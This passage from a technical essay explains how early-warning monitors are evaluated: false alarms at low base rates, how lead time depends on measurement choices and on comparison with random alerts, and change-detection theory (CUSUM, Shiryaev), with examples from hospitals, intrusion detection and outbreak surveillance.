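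Better sensitivity would barely help. If eCART caught every event at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, its PPV would rise only from 0.19% to 0.36%. To reach a PPV of 17.3% at its original sensitivity, it would have to cut false alarms from 28,000 per million readings to about 250. At a base rate of 1 in a million, it would have to cut them to two or three per million readings.

Negative predictive value has the opposite problem of being high for almost any monitor. In the Yale comparison, 99.1% to 99.5% of readings below the threshold were followed by 24 hours without an event, whichever score and threshold the researchers used, mostly because few patients deteriorate on any given day.

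The same arithmetic applies to road icing. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions*, analysed 48 million minutes of observations from road stations in South Korea. The road surface was at or below freezing in 27.2% of those minutes, but there was ice in only 1.5% of the freezing ones. Although a freezing surface is a precondition of icing, an alarm that sounded whenever the surface was at or below 0 °C would be wrong in more than 98% of the minutes it sounded.

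The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes, which may not be true. If deterioration is rarer on one ward because its patients are healthier, the patients who stay well may also have lower scores and trigger fewer false alarms.

Bayes' rule can also show how much of a fall in PPV a lower base rate explains. In the Wigan study, the PPV of the red alert fell from 60% to 39% when the researchers extended the test period, and the share of patients who deteriorated fell from 3.3% to 2.8%. With sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the lower base rate would have reduced PPV only to about 56%. This figure is approximate because PPV is calculated per alert and the base rate per patient, but the lower base rate clearly explains only a small part of the fall. The rest could be chance, as the first test had only 86 events, or the model may have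 become less accurate.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Intrusion detection systems search computer activity logs for signs of an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Stefan Axelsson argued that false alarms limit the usefulness of these systems more than missed attacks do. He published a fuller version in 2000 as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a positive result by the accuracy of the test alone. If a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

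Axelsson imagined a small organisation with a few tens of workstations and one security officer, who probably has other duties. Its computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each leaves traces in about ten records. Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions.

A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 then produces about one false alarm a day. If the system detects both intrusions, two out of three alarms are real, a PPV of about 66%. If it detects 70% of intrusions, PPV is still about 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the system raises 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so PPV is at most 2%. Axelsson thought nobody would care about the alarms at that point.

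He concluded that designers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect, rather than with the number of harmless events. Here, a false-alarm rate of just 0.1% of harmless events means 50 false alarms for every intrusion.

Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests. Several systems had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, and he estimated that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be real. A few systems, mostly those that look for the signatures of known attacks, came close to the requirement. He doubted that those results would hold elsewhere, partly because the harmless traffic in the largest test did not appear to vary enough between training and evaluation.

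The arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on how many records the system judges at a time. Axelsson fixed this unit at ten records and admitted that he had "somewhat skirted the issue" by doing so. If the system judged 1,000 records at a time, it would make 1,000 decisions a day, and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would again produce about one false alarm a day. If it detected both intrusions, PPV would again be about two thirds. The ratio of false alarms to real ones is a requirement that doesn't depend on the unit, and it is also the ratio that the security officer experiences.

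Axelsson had less evidence for how high that ratio can go before people stop responding. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested to him that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. Hospital staff evidently work with a higher share of false alerts. None of the six scores in the Yale study reached a PPV of 25% at either threshold, meaning more than three quarters of alerts were false, but the study doesn't show how carefully staff responded to each one.

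### When a cheap second check is enough

The main reply to Axelsson is that a low PPV matters only if responding to an alert takes a lot of work. If staff can resolve most alerts with a quick look, they can handle many false alarms. Hospitals already rely on this, since a NEWS total of 5 prompts a clinician to assess the patient and then decide whether to do more.

In Axelsson's organisation, 102 alarms a day at two minutes each would take the officer about three and a half hours, which is tedious but possible. But Axelsson thought the officer would learn to ignore the alarms even with enough time to investigate them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* rejects the two simplest responses, because acting on every signal costs too much when most are false, and ignoring the signals makes the system useless. It proposes policies that build a waiting time into the response.

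Another option is to automate the quick look so that it doesn't depend on anyone's patience. Suppose a second program examines only the 102 alarms, confirms 90% of the real ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones. On average, 1.8 of the two real alarms and one of the 100 false ones remain each day. The officer now receives about three alarms a day, and 64% of them are real. Two checks that are each far less specific thus almost reach the PPV that Axelsson thought would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

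The same second check would also help a monitor with eCART's accuracy at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Per million readings, the first stage produces 52 correct alerts and about 28,000 false ones. The second stage keeps 47 of the correct alerts and 280 of the false ones, which raises PPV from 0.19% to about 14%. The combined specificity is 99.972%, close to the 99.975% in the table above.

A monitor with a low PPV can therefore still be useful, but this reply depends on the two checks making different mistakes. The second check's 1% error rate has to hold for the cases that the first check misclassified. If both checks use the same information, those cases will tend to be hard for both. If the second program dismisses only 80% of the false alarms in Axelsson's example, 20 a day remain alongside the 1.8 real ones, and PPV is about 8%. A second check is more likely to help if it uses new evidence,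 as a doctor does by examining the patient instead of adding up the same six measurements again.

A second check can't recover events that the first one missed, and it wrongly dismisses some that the first one caught. In the eCART example, this lowers overall sensitivity from 52% to 47%. A lower first threshold could make up the loss but would create more cases to check. If the second check is slow, it also uses up some of the warning time.

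Two checks are not enough for the rarest events. At a base rate of 1 in a million, 100 million readings contain 100 events, and the same two checks would leave 47 correct alerts and about 28,000 false ones. Bringing PPV back to 17.3% would take a third check that removes more than 99% of those false alerts and keeps all 47 correct ones.

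## What lead time measures

A lead time depends on which alert it is measured from, which moment it is measured to and which events go into the average. Studies make these choices differently, and for one intensive-care score the choices change the median lead time from 11 hours to 81.

### Starting and stopping the clock

Suppose a patient's score passes the alert threshold at 10:00 on Monday, falls back by the afternoon, and passes it again at 16:00 on Thursday, two hours before a transfer to intensive care. The lead time is 80 hours if counted from the first alert and two hours if counted from the last. The longer figure is fair if Monday's alert was an early sign of the same illness, and the shorter one is fair if Monday's trouble was unrelated. Hospital records seldom show which was the case. Edelson and colleagues counted from the first alert of the ward stay, which gives the longer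 lead time.

The event that ends the lead time can be just as arbitrary. A transfer has to wait for a free bed, so a three-hour wait adds three hours to the lead time of every earlier alert. Detection delay is instead the time from the onset of illness to the alert. If patient A in the first section began to decline at 06:00, the 11:00 alert had a detection delay of five hours and a lead time of seven. Researchers who study disease outbreaks mostly report detection delay, while hospital researchers mostly report lead time.

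Leaving missed events out of the median lead time can make a worse monitor look better. Suppose a score warns of five events 20, 12, 8, 1 and 1 hours ahead, a median of 8. A stricter threshold delays each alert by an hour, so the last two events get no advance warning. The remaining lead times are 19, 11 and 7 hours, and their median is 11, even though every event got less warning. Counting the two missed events as zero hours lowers the median to 7.

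### The cap set by the prediction horizon

If an alert counts only when it comes within the prediction horizon, no lead time can be longer than the horizon. DeepiCARS, a Korean device, scores intensive-care patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of cardiac arrest in the next 12 hours. In *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*, Gim, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested it on the records of 30,487 admissions to a hospital that had no part in its development. (Two of the five authors, including the first, work for the manufacturer.) The researchers chose thresholds at which the device raised no more alarms than two older scores, NEWS2 at 7 and SOFA, a measure of organ failure, at 11. The device's median lead times at those thresholds were 11.42 and 11.50 hours, close to the 12-hour maximum.

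The 12-hour window largely determined those medians. In 53.8% and 58.3% of the admissions with an arrest, the score was already above the threshold when the window opened. For these patients, lead time ran from the first score inside the window, and successive scores were a median of 32 minutes apart. Since they make up more than half of the cases, the median has to be about 12 hours minus the wait for the next score. It shows that the alert was usually on by then, but not when it began.

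Without the cap, the first threshold crossing came a median of 72.42 and 80.84 hours before the arrest. Gim and colleagues report figures with and without the cap, and a reader who saw only one set would form a very different impression of the device.

Early alerts can lengthen the lead time and still count as false alarms, as they did for NEWS. The main DeepiCARS analysis excluded scores recorded more than 12 hours before an arrest, so alerts at that stage counted as neither correct nor false. When the researchers counted those scores as non-events, the PPV at the threshold matched to SOFA fell from 32.7% to 12.6%.

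A longer horizon tends to produce a longer lead time even if the monitor is no better. In *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, Singh (2026) forecast when a statistical test would begin to flag a share price as accelerating abnormally. Across three models and three false-alarm budgets, the median lead was 2.9 to 4.5 trading days at a 5-day horizon, 5.4 to 7.5 at 10 days, and 8.6 to 14.7 at 20 days. A single alert placed at random in those windows would have median leads of 3, 5.5 and 10.5 days. The forecasts had some skill, but it showed in the share of events they caught rather than in their lead times. One model caught 42.5% of events at the 10-day horizon with 1.64 false alerts per share per year, whereas isolated random alerts at that rate would have caught about 6%.

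### Time left to respond

Usable lead time is the lead time minus the time staff need to see the alert, examine the patient and act. Patient A's alert came seven hours before the transfer at a threshold of 5 and three hours before it at a threshold of 7. If an effective response takes two hours, the usable lead times are five hours and one hour. If it takes four, the earlier alert leaves three usable hours, but the later one comes an hour too late to help.

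Gadhoumi and colleagues classified alarms by their timing when they tested MEWS on "code blue" events, which are emergency calls for cardiac arrest, respiratory failure and similar crises, in intensive care. They set a minimum response time just before the event and a 12-hour prediction horizon before that. An alarm before the horizon is early, one within it is on time, one within the minimum response time is late, and one after the event has begun counts as missed. Only on-time alarms count as correct. If the minimum response time is one hour, an alarm is on time when it comes between 13 hours and one hour before the event.

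The share of events with an on-time alarm did not change significantly when the minimum lead time was raised from zero to six hours. However, most alarms in these patients came before the horizon opened. A score that is high for days will be high in almost any 12-hour window, including one that ends six hours before the event, so the steady result may reflect how long scores stay high more than how well they predict the timing of events.

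The minimum useful lead time depends on how long the response takes. An extra set of readings takes minutes, while a transfer to intensive care can take hours, so the same alert can come early enough for the readings but too late for the transfer.

### What random alerts achieve

A monitor can have a long lead time without using any information about the patient. For example, a device might raise alerts at random, at an average rate of 0.02 an hour, or about one every two days. Each patient stays for 96 hours, and some deteriorate at the end of the stay. The chance of at least one alert during the stay is 1 − e^(−0.02 × 96), or 85%, so an alert precedes 85% of the deteriorations. Half of the first alerts come within the first 28 hours, so the median lead time for those events is 68 hours.

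The device also raises an alert for 85% of the patients who stay well. If 5% of all patients deteriorate, 5% of the patients with an alert will deteriorate, the same share as among all patients. Yet someone who read only the sensitivity and the lead time would think the device better than any of the six hospital scores.

The lead time varies with the choices described above, even though nothing about the device changes:

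| Which alert counts | Events "caught" | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| First of the stay, caught events only | 85% | 68 hours |
| First of the stay, missed events as zero | 85% | 61 hours |
| Last before the event, caught events only | 85% | 28 hours |
| First in the final 24 hours, caught events only | 38% | 13 hours |
| First in the final 12 hours, caught events only | 21% | 6 hours |

A short horizon makes the device look much worse because it excludes most of the alerts that preceded an event only by chance. Those alerts still count when lead time is measured over a whole stay.

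Random alerts can appear to distinguish patients who have an arrest from those who do not. In the DeepiCARS study, patients who had an arrest stayed in intensive care for a median of 6.05 days, compared with 1.35 days for the others. Over stays of those lengths, the random device would raise an alert for 95% of patients with an arrest and 48% of those without, an apparent sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 52%. The difference arises only because a longer stay gives the device more chances to alert. Gim and colleagues avoided summarising performance by admission for this reason.

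By the same reasoning, the device's 81-hour median lead is not evidence of skill. At that threshold, DeepiCARS had an alarm in about 11% of all eight-hour blocks. Alerts scattered at random over as many blocks would have a median lead of about 106 hours in a stay of 6.05 days. The evidence of skill comes from the final 12 hours. The DeepiCARS score was already above its threshold for 58% of the patients when that window opened, while random alerts would reach about 16% of them during it.

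In outbreak detection, an alarm can count as a detection by chance. *Targeted Event Detection* (2010) gives the chance result for a detector that ignores the data and sounds an alarm with probability α at each time step. If an alarm at any of the first W steps of an event counts as a detection, this detector catches a share of 1 − (1 − α)^W of events. With daily checks, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a two-week window, it detects 51% of outbreaks.

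When sensitivity counts events and the false-alarm rate counts days, an area under the curve of 0.5 no longer marks chance. A monitor that raises alarms at random has an area of W ÷ (W + 1), where W is the length of the warning window in days. That is 0.5 for a one-day window but 0.93 for a two-week one. *Assessing the utility of public health surveillance* (Kleinman and Abrams, 2008) makes the general point that a useless test need not score 0.5 on such a curve. An area of 0.9 could therefore belong to a good monitor or to a random one with a two-week window.

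A lead time means little unless it is compared with the lead time that random alerts would achieve with the same false-alarm rate, window and lengths of stay.

### How seizure researchers test against chance

Researchers who try to predict epileptic seizures from recordings of brain activity routinely compare their methods with predictors that ignore the recording, such as one that raises alarms at random. They do this because a method that raises enough alarms will raise one before most seizures. Winterhalder, Maiwald and colleagues (2003) set out a standard procedure in *The seizure prediction characteristic*. The researcher first fixes the minimum time between an alarm and a seizure, which leaves room to intervene, and the occurrence period that follows, within which the seizure must come. The researcher also fixes the highest tolerable rate of false alarms, then compares the method's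 sensitivity with that of the predictors that ignore the recording.

Random alarms have an expected sensitivity of about 1 − e^(−false alarms per hour × occurrence period in hours). With one false alarm every ten hours and an occurrence period of two hours, they would catch about 18% of seizures. A method that caught four out of ten seizures would have more than twice that sensitivity, but random alarms would do at least that well about 9% of the time. With only ten seizures, the method would have to catch five before luck became an unlikely explanation, since random alarms would catch five or more about 2% of the time.

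This formula assumes that alarms are independent, but the section on false alarms showed that this is untrue on hospital wards. Gadhoumi and colleagues mention "alarm surrogates" as one alternative. The researcher moves the monitor's actual alarms to random times, keeping features such as their spacing, and recalculates the sensitivity. Repeating this many times shows how often the same pattern of alarms would have done as well by chance.

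They didn't run such a test on MEWS, but their results allow a rough one. They drew random 12-hour windows from the stays of patients who had no emergency, and found an alarm in 30% of them at a threshold of 4. In the 12 hours before a code blue, there was an alarm in 87% of cases. MEWS therefore did much better than the 30% one would expect if its alarms had nothing to do with the event. (By the usual patient-level count, the figures are 97% for patients with an emergency and 77% for those without, which makes both the sensitivity and the false alarms look higher.)

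Even that comparison somewhat overstates the score's performance. Nurses measured the patients who went on to have an emergency about 2.5 times as often as the others, and each measurement was another chance for an alarm. If those chances were independent, the extra measurements alone would raise 30% to about 59%. They are not independent, so 59% is too high, but some of the gap between 30% and 87% probably comes from more frequent measurement.

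### Alerts after doctors have already acted

Frequent measurement often means that someone is worried. An alert that comes after the worry began may precede the recorded event by a long time and still give the staff no new information.

Sepsis is a clear case, because doctors often start treatment before a patient meets the formal criteria. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested Epic's sepsis model on 77,582 past hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 3,766 (4.9%) met the criteria for sepsis. They searched the records for the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids. The model's AUROC was 0.62 when they included all predictions made before the patient met the criteria, but fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when they included only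 those made before the first sign of suspicion.

Suppose a doctor orders a blood culture at 08:00, the model raises an alert at 10:00, and the patient meets the criteria at 14:00. The lead time is four hours if measured to when the patient met the criteria, but minus two hours if measured to when the doctor acted. If the model's scores before doctors act rank patients no better than chance, any alerts it raises that early are much like those of the random device, and their lead times should be given no more credit.

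The result comes from one model at one institution, and the signs of suspicion are imperfect. Doctors order fluids and blood tests for many reasons, so in some patients the researchers may have cut off predictions before anyone had thought of sepsis. But the problem probably affects other models too, because records reflect what the staff think. DeepiCARS, for example, takes the time since the previous record as an input, and Gim and colleagues note that the pattern of measurement is informative because clinicians take measurements when they have a reason to. They didn't report lead times relative to any action by the staff.

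The study also counted deaths without attempted resuscitation as arrests, and its headline lead times combine them with arrests in which staff attempted resuscitation. Of the 2,782 admissions with an event, 76.5% ended in death without an attempt, and the records don't show which of these deaths followed a decision to withdraw life support. When staff already expect a death, an alert gives them no useful warning. The AUROC was 0.980 for deaths without attempted resuscitation and 0.870 for arrests in which staff attempted it, where a warning is most likely to matter.

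### Curves that combine accuracy and time

Since neither accuracy nor lead time is enough alone, several researchers have tried to combine them. The activity-monitoring curve, or AMOC, comes from Fawcett and Provost's *Activity Monitoring* (1999), which studied how to detect changes in behaviour, such as when a thief begins to use someone's phone account. In the slides for a later talk, also titled *Activity Monitoring*, Provost (2001) made the benefit of a correct alarm depend on its timing and recommended counting false alarms per unit of time.

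The curve plots the average delay from onset to first alarm against the false-alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. A lower curve is better because it means a shorter delay at the same false-alarm rate. The curve resembles the ROC curve, with delay in place of sensitivity.

Because sensitivity is no longer on the graph, the researcher must decide what delay to give a missed event. *Revisiting Non-Specific Syndromic Surveillance* (2021) assigns the full length of the outbreak. Suppose there are ten outbreaks of 20 days each. One detector finds all ten on day 8. Another finds eight on day 5 and misses two. Both have an average delay of 8 days and occupy the same point on the curve, although a health department might strongly prefer one to the other. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which deals partly with faults in sensor networks, reduces this problem by plotting missed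 alarms separately and comparing delays at the threshold where each method misses 5% of faults.

False alarms just before an outbreak can also make detection look faster than it is. *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled* counts the delay as zero, the best possible value, if the first alarm comes before the outbreak starts. The alarm still adds to the false-alarm rate on the other axis, but a detector that alarms often enough will approach zero delay without detecting anything. Only the part of the curve with few false alarms is therefore informative, and *Revisiting Non-Specific Syndromic Surveillance* measures the area under the curve only for false-alarm rates below 5%.

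The curve also requires a known onset, which real outbreaks rarely have. Researchers therefore add simulated outbreaks to real records, such as daily clinic visits. They add cases from a chosen day, run the detector, remove the cases and repeat from another day. *Can long-term historical data from electronic medical records improve surveillance for epidemics* describes a version that also accounts for chance alarms. The researchers ran each detector on the same records with and without the simulated epidemic, and counted an alarm as true only if it did not also occur without the epidemic.

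Injecting simulated outbreaks into real data lets researchers measure the detection delay exactly, but only for outbreaks they designed. If the simulated cases rise faster than real ones would, every detector looks quicker than it is. Researchers can simulate as many outbreaks as they need to estimate sensitivity precisely, but they can estimate the false-alarm rate only from the days of real data they have. If those days include an unrecognized outbreak, any correct alarms it triggers will be counted as false.

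Kleinman and Abrams, in *Evaluating Outbreak-Detection Methods Using Simulations*, added time as a third dimension to the curve of sensitivity against false-alarm rate. In the simplest of their three versions, they drew a separate curve for detection by day 1, by day 2 and so on, then lined the curves up to form a surface. The volume under the surface is 1 for a detector that finds every outbreak at the first possible moment without false alarms. The three versions gave similar results on simulated attacks.

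A single volume makes detectors easy to rank, but it doesn't show how they differ. At a given false-alarm rate, a detector that catches half of the outbreaks immediately and misses the rest adds as much volume as one that catches every outbreak at its halfway point. The volume also includes performance at false-alarm rates that no health department would accept.

Kleinman and Abrams (2008) measured the benefit of early detection in cases instead of time. They counted the cases that occurred on or after the day of detection, treated them as prevented, and tested this measure on about 20,000 simulated anthrax releases around Boston. The measure sensibly gives more weight to an early alarm in a large outbreak than to an equally early alarm in a small one. But the count is accurate only if the response takes no time and prevents every case from the day of the alarm onward.

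Hospital researchers more often use event-based recall and precision. *Early prediction of circulatory failure in the intensive care unit using machine learning* (Hyland et al., 2020) combined the two, and *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (Yèche, Burger et al., 2024) restates the definitions. Event recall is the share of events with at least one alarm inside the prediction horizon. Alarm precision is the share of alarms that fall inside the horizon of some event. Plotting one against the other at every threshold gives a curve based on whole events and individual alarms, much as staff experience them.

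Several alarms for one event can all count as correct. If a monitor raises ten alarms before one patient's collapse and one false alarm for each of ten other patients, its precision is 50%, but only one of the eleven patients with an alarm deteriorated. Hyland and colleagues limited repeat alarms by silencing the monitor for a set time after each alarm.

The curve doesn't show timing either, since an alarm 23 hours ahead and one an hour ahead count equally under a 24-hour horizon. Researchers therefore separately report lead time, measured from the first alarm inside the horizon to the event. Yèche and colleagues tested a standard model for predicting severe decline in intensive-care patients, using a 24-hour horizon. At 60% precision, event recall was 66.7% and the average lead time was 6.2 hours. At 80% precision, they fell to 52.4% and 3.4 hours. These averages exclude missed events. Counting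 each missed event as zero hours would lower them to 4.1 and 1.8 hours.

Random alerts would do better on this measure, with an average lead of at least 12 hours for the events they caught. The model's alarms came later because they depended on the patient's condition, and patients may not look ill the day before they collapse.

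## Why fewer false alarms cost time

An alarm based on data can't detect a change until the data change and the change stands out from ordinary variation. Quickest change detection, a branch of statistics, covers how short the delay between the change and the alarm can be for a given rate of false alarms.

*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) sets out the standard problem. Measurements arrive one at a time, and their probability distribution changes at some unknown moment. The monitor should raise an alarm soon after the change and rarely before it. The average time to a false alarm, γ (gamma), is the average number of observations before an alarm if the distribution never changes. With hourly readings, γ = 1,000 means a false alarm about every six weeks. Detection delay is also counted in observations.

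In one example, the average of a noisy series rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. The change is too small to see on a graph, and a good detection method needs about 500 observations after the rise to find it. Each observation provides almost no evidence of so small a change, so the method has to combine evidence from many of them.

### The CUSUM rule

The first control charts used in factories raise an alarm when a single measurement falls outside fixed limits. They are slow to detect small changes because they use only the latest measurement. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed using a running total instead, called the cumulative sum or CUSUM.

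For each new measurement x, one calculates how probable it would be after the change, f₁(x), divides that by how probable it would be before the change, f₀(x), and takes the logarithm. The result is positive if the measurement fits the changed state better and negative if it fits the normal state better. One adds it to the total, and if the total falls below zero, one resets it to zero:

new total = max(0, old total + ln[f₁(x) ÷ f₀(x)])

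The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. Without the reset, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total, and a real change would have to cancel it before the alarm could go off.

Suppose the measurements follow a bell curve and the change raises their average by one standard deviation. The logarithm is then x − 0.5, where x is the distance from the normal average in standard deviations. In this invented run, the change comes at observation 6.

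| Observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| x − 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.6 | 0.9 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

Observations 3 and 6 are identical, although one comes before the change and the other after it. They can be distinguished only by using later measurements. The alarm comes at observation 8 with a threshold of 2, and at observation 11 with a threshold of 4. A chart that reacts only to single readings above 3 would have raised no alarm.

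Over many such runs, a threshold of 2 produces a false alarm about every 39 observations and an average delay of about 4 observations. A threshold of 4 produces a false alarm about every 340 observations and an average delay of about 8. Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 therefore removes nearly nine out of ten false alarms but adds about four observations to the average delay.

### The logarithmic rule

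In 1971 Gary Lorden asked how short the delay could be under any rule. He considered every rule with at least a given γ and judged each by its worst case, the average delay when the change comes at the least favourable moment, after the most misleading data. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, credits him with the first theory of this kind. He showed that CUSUM approaches the best possible delay as γ grows, and in 1986 George Moustakides proved that it achieves the best possible delay for every γ. CUSUM's worst case is a change that begins when the total is zero. If the total is higher, the alarm comes sooner.

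For large γ, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(γ) ÷ D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. It is the average evidence that one observation provides after the change, measured by the logarithm that CUSUM adds up. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. For a bell curve whose average shifts by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2.

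Before the change, the total tends to fall, so it reaches a high threshold only through an unlucky run of measurements. Such runs become exponentially rarer as the threshold rises, so a threshold of about ln(γ) is enough to give an average of γ observations between false alarms. After the change, the total rises by D per observation on average, so it takes about ln(γ) ÷ D observations to reach the threshold. Cutting false alarms tenfold always raises the threshold by ln(10), or about 2.3, which adds about 2.3 ÷ D observations to the delay.

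A shift of half a standard deviation has D = 0.125. For this shift, the formula gives a delay of about 55 observations at γ = 1,000, and each further tenfold cut in false alarms adds about 18. For a shift of one standard deviation, D is 0.5, and each tenfold cut adds about 5.

The short formula estimates the extra delay from each tenfold cut in false alarms more reliably than it estimates the total delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee give a fuller formula with an added constant, which can be large. The next table compares the short formula with CUSUM's average delay, calculated from a standard approximation.

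| γ | Half a standard deviation: formula | Half a standard deviation: CUSUM | One standard deviation: formula | One standard deviation: CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 31 | 14 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 74 | 49 | 18 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 92 | 67 | 23 | 20 |

CUSUM's delay is shorter than the formula's in every row, so the formula does not give a strict minimum at these values of γ. But the increase in delay from one row to the next soon settles at the predicted 18 and 5 observations. Published calculations show the same gap. For a one-standard-deviation shift on a chart with a false alarm every 465 observations, SigmaXL, a supplier of statistics software, gives an average delay of 10.4 observations, compared with 12.3 from the formula.

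Halving the size of a shift divides D by four, so each tenfold cut in false alarms adds four times as much delay. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, each such cut delays detection by about 460 observations.

### From detection delay to lead time

If the data start to change some time before the event, that interval is the precursor period, and

lead time = precursor period − detection delay

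If patient A's decline began 12 hours before the transfer, a detection delay of five hours left seven.

Suppose a ward takes hourly readings, and illness shifts them by half a standard deviation starting 48 hours before a crisis. The CUSUM figures above then give an average lead time of 33 hours at γ = 100 and 17 hours at γ = 1,000. At γ = 10,000 the average delay is 49 hours, so the alarm comes, on average, an hour after the crisis.

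With a precursor of only 12 hours, the average delay is too long even at γ = 100, which already means a false alarm every four days per patient. Cutting the average delay to about 10 hours would mean a false alarm every 40 hours per patient. No threshold gives useful warning at a tolerable false-alarm rate, because 12 hours of readings don't contain enough evidence.

These are averages, and some patients' alerts will come sooner. If the delay is longer than the precursor, the monitor misses the event. Delay therefore causes both missed events and short warnings, which fits the finding by Edelson and colleagues that a stricter threshold reduced both sensitivity and lead time for every score.

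A more informative score has a larger D, so it can warn earlier at the same false-alarm rate. With a higher threshold, it could instead produce fewer false alarms but warn no earlier. In theory, eCART can therefore be more specific than NEWS and still warn later at the same sensitivity, but a better score does not have to warn later.

### The price of rarity

PPV falls sharply when events become rare, as the section on false alarms showed. A system monitoring a continuous stream can restore it by waiting for more evidence before alerting, and the formula gives the resulting delay.

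Suppose one event occurs in every N observations, and the monitor catches a share s of events in time. Over N observations, it raises s correct alarms on average and about N ÷ γ false ones:

PPV = s ÷ (s + N ÷ γ)

If events become ten times rarer, N rises tenfold, and γ must also rise tenfold to keep PPV the same. That adds ln(10) ÷ D observations to the delay.

For example, half of a monitor's alarms are correct if there is one event per 10,000 observations, γ is also 10,000, and the monitor catches every event. The delay is then about 49 observations for a shift of half a standard deviation. Keeping PPV at 50% raises the delay to about 67 observations when the event is ten times rarer and 86 when it is a hundred times rarer. For a shift of one standard deviation, the three delays are about 15, 20 and 24 observations.

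At a base rate of one in a million, eCART would have needed a specificity of 99.99975% per reading to keep its PPV, which looks out of reach for any single reading. A monitor that adds up evidence across readings can reach that specificity with only a few dozen more readings, provided each brings new evidence and the precursor lasts long enough.

A precursor of 60 observations would leave 11 observations of lead time in the first case above and none in the second. The delay then grows faster than the formula implies, because the monitor catches a smaller share of events as more delays exceed the precursor. To maintain PPV, γ has to rise more than tenfold, and the higher threshold delays the alarms further.

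### A version that includes the base rate

Albert Shiryaev's version of the problem, from the 1960s, assumes that the change has a known probability of occurring at each step. After every observation, the monitor uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the change has already happened. It raises an alarm when that probability reaches, say, 99%, so at most 1% of alarms are false. Shiryaev proved that, for a given share of false alarms, this method has the shortest average delay.

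CUSUM lets designers choose the time between false alarms, whereas Shiryaev's rule lets them choose PPV directly. The evidence needed for an alarm then depends on the base rate. An equivalent form of the rule compares accumulated evidence with a threshold proportional to 1 ÷ ρ. If the change is ten times rarer, the threshold is ten times higher, which again delays the alarm by about ln(10) ÷ D observations.

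Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated the rule for a shift of one standard deviation and a 1% chance of change per step. When the share of false alarms fell from 0.56% to 0.056%, the average delay rose by 4.7 observations, from 13.9 to 18.6, close to the predicted increase of five.

The difficulty is knowing ρ. A hospital can estimate it from past admissions, but nobody can estimate it for an event that has never occurred or has gone unrecorded. CUSUM works without ρ, but its PPV is then unknown.

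When the event is very rare, a monitor usually raises many false alarms and restarts many times before the real change. The best rule in that situation is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a relative of CUSUM that sums the evidence over every possible starting time for the change instead of using only the most likely one. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) found a significant difference between the two procedures only for small changes.

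### Gradual and unfamiliar changes

Patients usually get worse over hours rather than in a single jump. Suppose the average reading rises by 0.05 standard deviations every hour. The evidence must still add up to about ln(γ), but it now grows roughly with the cube of time, so it accumulates slowly at first. By the same approximation as before, the delay is about 22 hours at γ = 100, 26 hours at 1,000 and 28 hours at 10,000. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the change to become large enough to notice, and each further tenfold cut in false alarms adds only about three hours.

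CUSUM also requires an assumption about the size of the change. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, notes that a CUSUM chart designed for a particular shift has the shortest delay for that shift. It is slower than necessary for other shifts. At γ = 1,000, a chart designed for a shift of one standard deviation takes about 39 observations to detect a shift of half that size, compared with 31 for a chart designed for the smaller shift. For a quarter of a standard deviation, it takes nearly 150 instead of 83. The opposite mistake adds less delay, since a chart designed for half a standard deviation detects a full one in about 12 observations instead of 10. Designing for a small change is therefore safer when the size is uncertain.

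Another solution is to estimate the change from the data while monitoring. Lorden showed that such a method can achieve the same leading term, ln(γ) ÷ D, for every size of change within a broad family of distributions. But it generally needs the past observations as well as a running total, and designers must still know what normal data look like.

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, assume even less. Their monitor checks whether an autonomous agent's surroundings still behave as its designers' model predicts, and it limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the model at odds that give no expected profit if the model is right. With a 1% limit, it raises the alarm when the money has grown a hundredfold. It averages over many betting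 strategies to cope with unknown changes.

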